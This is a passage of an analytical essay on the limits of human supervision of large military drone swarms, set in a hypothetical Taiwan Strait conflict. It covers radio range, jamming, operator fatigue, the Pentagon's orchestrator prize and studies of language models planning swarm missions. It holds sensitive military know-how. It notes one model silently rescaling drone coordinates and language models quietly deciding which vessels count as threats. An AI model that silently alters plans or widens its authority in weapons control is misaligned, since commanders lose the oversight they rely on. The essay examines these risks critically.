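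Most of Ukraine's experience comes from a land front, where drones often fly a few kilometres and pilots can hide in cellars. The claims below about the strait are inferences from geography, arithmetic and the problems Ukrainian units have had.

The curve of the Earth limits the range of direct radio contact, although radio waves bend slightly over the horizon. A common approximation for the maximum range in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. The formula gives these limits.

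| Operator's antenna | Drone flying at 50 metres | Drone boat with a 2-metre mast |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, 20 metres up | 48 km | 24 km |
| Coastal hill, 100 metres up | 70 km | 47 km |
| Mountain, 1,000 metres up | 159 km | 136 km |
| Relay aircraft, 3,000 metres up | 255 km | 231 km |

An operator on a low hill in Taiwan could therefore reach a low-flying drone about halfway across the strait, but not one near the Chinese coast. A mountain antenna could reach much farther, but it cannot move and would be easy to find. High-definition video usually fails at shorter distances than these geometric limits. According to RUSI's commentary, it can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, though newer equipment extends its range to ten kilometres and beyond.

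A relay aircraft or a satellite solves the problem of distance but makes many drones depend on one link. Lasar's Group put Starlink satellite terminals on its bombers so that pilots could work from the rear (DroneXL (2026)). In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister persuaded Elon Musk to disable the terminals that Russian forces were using, which affected their battlefield command, according to the Kyiv Independent. The supplier's decision alone took a link away from a whole army. In a war over Taiwan, China might also jam satellites, attack them or destroy their ground stations.

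Even a short break in a shared link can disrupt an operator for a long time, because the drones go on finding vessels and storing pictures. Suppose the link fails for 15 minutes and every request made in that time is waiting when it returns. An operator who is normally busy half the time needs another 15 minutes to catch up. One who is busy 70 percent of the time needs 35 minutes, and one who is busy 90 percent of the time needs two and a quarter hours. By then many of the pictures would be useless, since a ship travelling at 15 knots covers seven kilometres during the outage itself.

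Jamming of satellite navigation could also undermine geographic limits that a commander set in advance, because a drone needs an accurate position to stay within them. Ukrainian drones can navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with maps or earlier pictures, but open water offers few landmarks. If a drone's estimate of its position drifted by two kilometres, it might treat a ferry lane as part of the attack zone. The operator might not notice the error, because the map would show the drone's estimated position.

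Bad weather would affect many drones at once. Strong winds are common in the strait in winter, and typhoons arrive in summer and autumn. A drone with a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour would take 2.6 hours to cross against a wind of 50 kilometres an hour, instead of the usual 1.3. Watling reports that strong wind sharply cuts the endurance of reconnaissance drones and that FPV drones do not work in bad weather. He also found that assault units prefer to attack in such weather, or at the times of day when heat cameras lose contrast. An invasion fleet cannot cross in a storm, but its commanders could choose a day when the sea is calm enough for ships and visibility is too poor for small drones.

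Civilian and friendly traffic adds to the operator's work, and in a war it would be harder to identify. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, but some would switch off their transmitters and others would report false positions because of jamming. Aircraft from several countries might also be crossing the same airspace. The operator would have to identify more of this traffic from pictures, which is the part of the job that suffers first when the link is poor.

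### Losing drones and losing operators

Losing drones leaves an operator with fewer to supervise but creates other work. If an operator with 20 loses six, the ratio changes from 1:20 to 1:14, and somebody has to work out which drones have crashed and which have only lost contact, then close the gaps in the search line. In the experiment with disappearing drones, people also tended to find a slightly smaller group at least as demanding as the one they had before. Watling says armies must expect to lose reconnaissance drones steadily, so tracing lost drones and closing gaps would be part of the ordinary workload.

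Losing an operator leaves more drones for each of the others to supervise. Suppose four people supervise 112 drones, or 28 each, which puts them all at the 70 percent ceiling. If one operator drops out and the others take over the drones, each has about 37 and is busy 93 percent of the time. The average wait rises from 70 seconds to seven minutes. If each operator had started with 20 drones, losing one operator would raise the average wait only from 30 seconds to one minute. A force that expects casualties therefore needs a lower ratio on the first day than the one calculated for peacetime.

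Russian forces search for Ukrainian drone pilots and strike them with artillery, glide bombs and other drones, according to Watling. Pilots must stay still while flying FPV drones, and a reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team cannot leave quickly.

RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary, argues that a high ratio makes operators safer because fewer of them need to be near the front, they give off fewer signals, and small teams can spread out and move often. This is persuasive about the number of casualties, but each remaining operator is worth more to the enemy. Killing the only person who controls a hundred drones stops them all or leaves them without supervision, whereas killing an FPV pilot stops one. A second operator at another site could be ready to take over, but would have to follow the same battle closely enough to understand it, and the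 real ratio would then be 2:100.

### How tired operators change the numbers

Accounts of Ukraine's multi-drone crews describe their jobs but not how long their shifts last or how their mistakes increase over a day. The evidence on attention suggests that operators would perform badly on a long shift at the screen. The people who watched a clock in Mackworth's experiment and the soldiers who checked five aircraft on paper became less attentive within an hour, even though none of them was in danger.

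The shortage of trained people makes long shifts more likely. Ukraine trained more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025, but only 437 received the highest qualification, according to Macaulay. The country aims to build about 19,000 FPV drones a day in 2026. Many of those drones fly only once, so these figures exaggerate the gap between drones and operators, but they show why commanders would be reluctant to let a good operator rest.

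Swarm software may make each hour more tiring. A pilot flying one bomber drone has about 25 minutes of relatively quiet flying between take-off and attack, which gives the pilot some rest. With five drones and automatic routes, the pilot can go from one attack run to the next without that rest, and might handle five times as many strikes in an hour, with the strain of each.

A modest slowdown is enough to make requests wait much longer. If fatigue adds ten seconds to each request, it has the same effect as the ten seconds of switching time in the earlier example. An operator with 28 drones may feel only a little slower, but the average request waits about eight times as long.

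Relieving operators often would help with fatigue, but it takes more people. If two people share each eight-hour shift and swap every hour, one position needs six people a day instead of three. A swarm of 100 drones then has one operator at any moment but six over a day, or about 17 drones for each trained person. At each of the 24 daily handovers, the new operator has to learn where everything is, which drones have failed and which approvals still stand. Longer turns would mean fewer handovers but more fatigue, and the best length would depend on how busy the airspace is.

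### When the mission continues without the operator

The strongest counterargument is that software makes jamming matter less. In a 2025 report cited by Macaulay, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, says that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that reach and engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones can then do what used to take eight or nine, so the operator has fewer drones to supervise for each target.

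Ukrainian pilots are less enthusiastic about one such tool, "pixel lock", which keeps a drone on course for an object that the pilot has selected on the screen. An experienced commander told Watling that pilots would never use it while they still had video, because against most targets it led to "a massive reduction in effectiveness". The two accounts are compatible, because software does better than a pilot who has lost video but worse than one who still has it. Watling's interviewees found the tool useful against things with a regular outline, such as radars and antennas. Ships also have regular outlines, but those of a landing ship and a car ferry may be very similar.

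Better guidance also does not restore supervision. If an operator launches 100 drones into heavy jamming and keeps contact with 10, the operator is supervising only 10. The other 90 may reach their targets more often than hand-flown drones would, and a commander may be right to send them. But the success rates count hits on the chosen object, so an accurate strike on the wrong boat can count as a success.

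Jamming therefore does more harm when human pilots take over a swarm's drones for the attack, because they need the link at the end of the flight, closest to the enemy's jammers. A break in the link matters less if the operator has already approved the target and the drones can do the rest. The next step is to let the drones find targets after they lose contact, so the operator does not have to approve anything under jamming. OSW expects Ukraine to hand that decision to the drones sooner or later, because it is fighting for its existence. According to Kyiv Post, Bondar reported in April 2026 that Russia had probably already used a fully autonomous system in combat.

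Designers can also use autonomy to support supervision. A drone that flies itself can leave the jammed area, send a still picture and a short message, and wait for an answer before it goes back. Ground robots in Ukraine do something similar when they drive themselves across short stretches without a signal and return to their operator's control on the other side. An armed drone over the strait would lose time doing this. If it has to fly ten kilometres to regain contact, the round trip takes eight minutes at 150 kilometres an hour, during which a landing craft travelling at 15 knots gets almost four kilometres closer to the beach.

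## Can better interfaces and AI assistants raise the ratio?

Better software can let one person send out more drones, but it helps that person much less in keeping track of them. With Xu and colleagues' headset display, each drone covered an average of 39.6 inspection points in a fleet of five, 38.2 in a fleet of ten and 32.1 in a fleet of 15. The 15 drones together still covered about a quarter more points than the ten, but pilots knew less about their drones' condition in the larger fleets than with five. A commander might accept that to search more sea, but probably should not when approving strikes.

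Designers have four main ways to help an overloaded operator. They can prepare group orders in advance, build displays that highlight problems, have software take over tasks when the operator is busy, or divide the drones among several people. The Pentagon is also running a competition for AI software that would let one person command a mixed fleet in plain English.

### Orders prepared in advance

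A play is a prepared tactic like those in OFFSET. Somebody designs and tests it before the mission, and the operator chooses a few settings, such as the area, the number of drones and the time limit. Starting a prepared plan did not raise the OFFSET commanders' workload.

Plays can also keep an operator informed, because someone who has practised a play knows what should happen next and can notice when it doesn't.

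The savings end when something happens that no play covers. The operator then has to build a new play under pressure or use one that roughly fits. A play can also hide an important choice. For example, an order to search with the five nearest drones may send an armed one without the operator realising it. Designers can easily solve that problem by having the interface list the chosen drones before they leave.

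Prepared behaviours also limit what an AI assistant can get wrong. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then plans flights for up to five simulated drones. In an early version, the models wrote the code for sending out the drones, and one model rescaled the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The researchers replaced that code with a fixed tool that a model can use but not rewrite.

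### Displays that pick out problems

An exception display shows drones doing the same thing as one symbol and highlights any that depart from the plan. If an operator takes three seconds to check each symbol, grouping a hundred drones into ten symbols cuts the time to check them all from five minutes to 30 seconds. Porat and colleagues' experiment with health icons is good evidence that such displays can raise the ratio.

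However, an exception display highlights only problems that the software can detect. It also makes the operator less likely to notice other problems by chance, such as a working drone following the wrong boat.

Designers could partly make up for this by occasionally showing the operator a random drone that the software hasn't flagged. If five in a hundred of these drones have a problem that the software can't recognise, an operator who checks one a minute will take 20 minutes on average to find the first. That is too slow to save a particular fishing boat, but it may be quick enough to reveal early in a shift that the software keeps mistaking fishing boats for landing craft.

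Mixed fleets are also harder to supervise, because each manufacturer tends to supply its own controls. In October 2026 the American company Forterra introduced OneLink, a single interface for machines from different makers. Forterra argues that operators would no longer have to learn a new layout for each machine or switch between several (Ceder 2026, *One user interface, multiple autonomous systems*). The company says an Army training centre already uses OneLink.

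A shared interface should reduce the time an operator spends on each drone, although Ceder gives no figure for how many machines one person can handle with it. Similar symbols can also mislead the operator. If one maker's boat turns back when it loses contact and another's continues to its target, the operator needs to be able to tell them apart.

### Automation that responds to overload

Software could also take over some tasks only while the operator is overloaded. This requires a running measure of workload, such as the score the OFFSET researchers calculated. In a simple version, the software would handle routine requests while the score was above 60. Hunt and colleagues cite an adaptive swarm interface that uses near-infrared light to measure activity in the operator's brain.

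The OFFSET scores would have been a poor trigger for software that takes work away from an overloaded commander. Stress inflated the scores, so the software might have taken work away from a commander who was only waiting to start. The scores also left out changes in visual work, so the software could have missed a commander who had too much to look at.

Even with perfect measurements, this remedy removes decisions from the operator's view when the most is going wrong. Suppose 40 requests arrive in ten minutes and the software settles 25 of them. When the rush ends, the operator doesn't know what happened to those 25 drones. Reading a one-line summary of each, at five seconds a line, takes about two minutes. Knowing what the fleet is doing is worth that time, so designers should build in the summaries and the time to read them.

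Alternatively, the operator could press a button to hand over routine requests to the software. This takes a moment of attention, but the operator then knows which decisions the software is making. This design is probably better for armed drones, as long as the software handles only requests about problems like flat batteries and blocked routes, and not strikes.

### Dividing the swarm among several people

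Supervisors can divide a swarm by area, as OFFSET's two commanders did, or by duty. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial in which two people each supervised one group from a fleet of 17 flying, legged and tracked robots, a ratio of about 1:8. In the same researchers' simulations, one person supervised 40 robots.

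Sharing all the work can cut delays, but only if the supervisors already know what is going on. In the earlier queueing example, if two people supervise 28 drones each, requests wait 70 seconds on average. If they share one queue and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to 29 seconds, but both people have to follow all 56 drones. If that adds five seconds to handling each request, the average wait is back to 70 seconds, and if it adds ten, the average wait is four and a half minutes.

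Dividing the work by duty avoids some of this switching. On the imagined patrol, one person could assign search areas and handle faults, another could identify vessels, and a third could judge strikes. Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team divided its work similarly, and Porat and colleagues' fence-patrol results also support giving each person one kind of task.

A team's weak point is what its members fail to tell one another. The person judging strikes may never learn that the person identifying vessels saw a fishing boat beside the landing craft. In the second Patriot accident, an officer ordered launchers to be ready without realising that subordinate units were in automatic mode. A team therefore needs a shared record of what each person has seen and decided, and of what the software may do without human approval.

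Three supervisors for 20 drones make a ratio of about 1:7, so this remedy lowers the ratio where one person was doing all three jobs badly. Planners who are short of people will not like it, but it is the only one of the four remedies that increases total human attention.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator competition

An orchestrator is software that turns an operator's spoken or written intent into instructions for many different vehicles. On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in awards for one. The Navy, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, organised the competition. According to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted people to give orders in plain language, "not by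 clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

The main reason was a shortage of people. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* says commanders can't spare troops to operate one drone at a time, as Ukrainian units do. Earlier American swarms had been modest or closely scripted. One Navy programme used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another flew choreographed routines.

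The Pentagon had paid for similar software before. In November 2024 it chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototypes for coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles, according to Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024).

The new competition was planned to run for six months in five phases, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations. Companies had until January 25 to apply, and those selected had to be able to start testing within ten days of being notified. Only companies that completed one phase could enter the next. DroneDJ (2026) quotes the Pentagon's descriptions of the later phases, which include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the contest covers much more than steering.

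Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes the guidance to companies. Their software must work with unreliable communications and may eventually have to run without access to remote data centres. It must also show operators realistically whether they can reach their drones and what the drones will do by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". NextGen Defense adds that the drones must stay within constraints that the operator sets, and the software must fit existing military vehicles with little modification.

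The warning about false assumptions of control is the best part of the guidance for meaningful supervision. If an operator's map shows 20 drones but only 12 can receive an order, the operator needs to know that before relying on an abort command. Donovan likewise said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He also wanted to act faster "to overwhelm our adversaries". These aims can conflict because the operator needs time to understand what the system is doing.

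Breaking Defense reports that, in theory, an ordinary service member could command the whole group without special training, which would make the drones much easier to staff. But OFFSET's commanders caught some problems because they had spent years learning how their software behaved. Someone who has learned only how to talk to an orchestrator may not recognise a bad plan.

On January 8, a few days before the launch, a small experiment showed what a working system might look like. One leading drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one person had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The division of work is sensible, but the ratio was only 1:4 and the operator had only three targets to choose.

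### Who took part, and what OpenAI agreed to do

The competition attracted well-known AI companies as well as defence firms. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered together and were working on the whole project. Anthropic submitted a proposal during a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

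Google's proposal was among those that advanced in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but the company withdrew on February 11. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

OpenAI took part in a US drone swarm trial through two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected, including Applied Intuition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets, they said. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* says the company would supply only an open-source model,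 not its most advanced ones.

Some defence officials wanted a similar limit for everyone. According to The Decoder, they told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control how the drones behave.

On November 19, 2026, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge ended. The contest was meant to last six months and had by then run for ten. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center" and that the project was building capabilities that cut operators' workload. Newsroom America's report of the announcement includes no workload measurements or error rates to support this.

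### One order, from voice to action

One of the sample orders in the Pentagon's guidance tells vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The operator of the imagined patrol might give this order to all 20 drones.

The software first turns the spoken order into text. A language model then turns the text into constraints, such as where to wait and which line to watch. It must also determine what counts as a threat and whether the drones should report, follow or attack a vessel that crosses the line, because the order specifies only when the waiting ends. Next, the software gives each drone a position and a job, and the operator confirms the plan. The drones carry it out, perhaps an hour later, when the operator is busy with something else.

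| Stage | A possible misunderstanding | What the operator needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Engine noise hides the word "unless" | The words the software recorded |
| Text to constraints | Any vessel counts as a threat, or crossing the line permits an attack | The line on a map, the vessels that count, and what happens after a crossing |
| Constraints to vehicles | An armed drone gets a job meant for an unarmed one | Each drone's position, job and weapon |
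| Confirmation | The summary leaves out the rule on attacks | The full rule, with anything the software added clearly marked |
| Execution | Some drones never receive the order, or the situation changes | Which drones have the order, when it expires and whether a cancellation can reach them |

The most dangerous mistake is for the assistant to misread a constraint in the operator's order, because the error may not show on the map. Twenty drones waiting behind Line Bravo look the same whether they will report a ship or attack it. Repeating the order back to the operator wouldn't help, since its wording caused the confusion. The display would have to state what the drones will do, for example that drones 4 and 9 will attack any landing craft that crosses the line before 14:00.

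The software could also test the order on the past hour's traffic and list the vessels that would have triggered it. If the list contains three fishing boats, the operator can correct the order before any drone acts on it. This check would take perhaps a minute, which is more practical for an operator who gives a few lasting orders than for one who gives a new order every minute.

The example also shows a weakness in limiting a language model to translation. When an order is vague, the model's translation may determine which vessels count as threats and whether the drones may attack them. OpenAI's reported limit would keep its model from controlling weapons directly, but the translation could still affect what they hit. The limit is much safer if the software treats "attack" as a separate command that needs its own approval and requires clarification when an order is unclear.

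### How often language models get it wrong

A fixed list of permitted actions stops many bad plans, but not misunderstood orders. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) used small open models to turn orders into plans for a simulated swarm. A conventional program then rejected any plan that was badly formed or used an action not on the list. After extra training, 72 percent of one model's plans passed without any examples to copy, up from none before the training, and 98 percent passed with two examples.

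When the check rejects a plan, the operator mostly loses time and can try again. A plan that passes may be worse, because it can use only permitted actions and still send the drones toward a boat the operator told them to avoid. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that passing the check does not prove the model understood the order.

Larger models would probably do better, but small ones matter because a military orchestrator may have to work without a remote data centre. Speech recognition and translation into English took another four to five seconds per order, in which time a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers about 200 metres.

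Human review can greatly affect the results. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten drone operators plan missions for three simulated drones. The drones had to map a disaster area, find survivors and keep a radio link open. Each operator tried four methods in ten scenes.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time |
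|---|---|---|
| People wrote the code by hand | 87% | 21 min 35 s |
| Language model alone | 11% | 6 min 33 s |
| Model with background knowledge and examples, no human review | 62% | 6 min 27 s |
| The same model with human review | 94% | 7 min 43 s |

The designers have a good case here, since people and software together did better than either alone. But writing code is an unusually slow way to control drones, so an ordinary map display might have closed much of the time gap. Without review, the most common cause of failure was dangerous wind that appeared after take-off, so the operators probably helped by correcting plans during flights as well as before them.

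Operators rated their workload at 71 out of 100 when they wrote code, 28 when they reviewed the model's plans, and 43 when they did not review them. It is odd that the rating was higher without the review, because reviewing is extra work. Ji and colleagues also discuss the two lower figures as if they were swapped, so those figures are poor evidence of how tiring it is to review plans.

Reviewing the plan added an average of 76 seconds to a mission with three drones. If a hundred drones needed 33 separate plans like this, one person would take about 42 minutes to review them. A single plan for all hundred would be quicker to approve, but the reviewer could more easily miss an error about one drone.

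People often like working with these assistants. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants who used drones to assess casualties reported less workload with an AI assistant and rated it highly for trust. But high trust encourages automation bias, where people accept the assistant's advice even when it is wrong. A better test would insert errors into the advice and measure how many participants caught them.

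Approving every plan can also be too slow. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) reports a small pilot in which people approved all 14 plans before robots took batteries apart. Their workload was low, but the average time from instruction to action was 198 seconds. A landing craft travelling at 15 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in that time.

### Forty robots and an interruption every five seconds

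Chen and colleagues' system is the best evidence that language models can help one person direct a large group of different robots. In a simulated accident at a chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots of five types. The designers wrote the mission's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying order and timing, such as that robots must put out a fire before rescuing the people near it. A language model could suggest only steps that followed those rules, and a separate program assigned the steps to robots.

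The system completed 96 percent of its tasks. The best rival system completed 76 percent, and the rivals that let a language model write every robot's actions completed less than 26 percent. An orchestrator should therefore use a language model for only part of the planning and have conventional software enforce the rules.

Chen and colleagues also report 77 percent fewer operator interventions and 49 percent less physiological stress. The operator still used the interface often, 140 times in an 11-minute mission, or about once every five seconds, though they describe this remaining involvement as sparse. If a hundred robots each needed the same attention, the operator would have to act every two seconds.

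Most of those actions involved identifying what the robots' cameras had found or checking the software's identification, the same job that filled the hour on the imagined patrol. The assistant took over the planning, which people find slow and difficult, but the operator still had to identify and check sightings, and that work grows with their number.

Sautenkov and colleagues got a similar result without any human operators. Their drones found the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 simulated missions (96 percent). In five of the 11 failures, the language model sent no drone near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the recognition software missed it. An operator could catch the first kind by checking the planned route on the map, but would have little chance of catching the second.

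A typical mission also sent back 37 pictures, many of them irrelevant. In a typical wildfire mission, 43 percent were false alarms. At ten seconds a picture, an operator would need about six minutes to review all 37, roughly as long as the flight. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest ranking the pictures and grouping similar ones, which would save time but might push a useful picture down the list.

Each drone added to these missions saved less time than the one before. Five drones cut the average flight time from 505 seconds to 363, and the paper's formula suggests that no number of drones could cut it below 332, because each one still has to fly to the search area and back. Adding the second drone achieved half of the possible saving. Over the strait, a drone launched 60 kilometres from its search area at 150 kilometres an hour would spend 48 minutes on the round trip, however many others flew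 with it.
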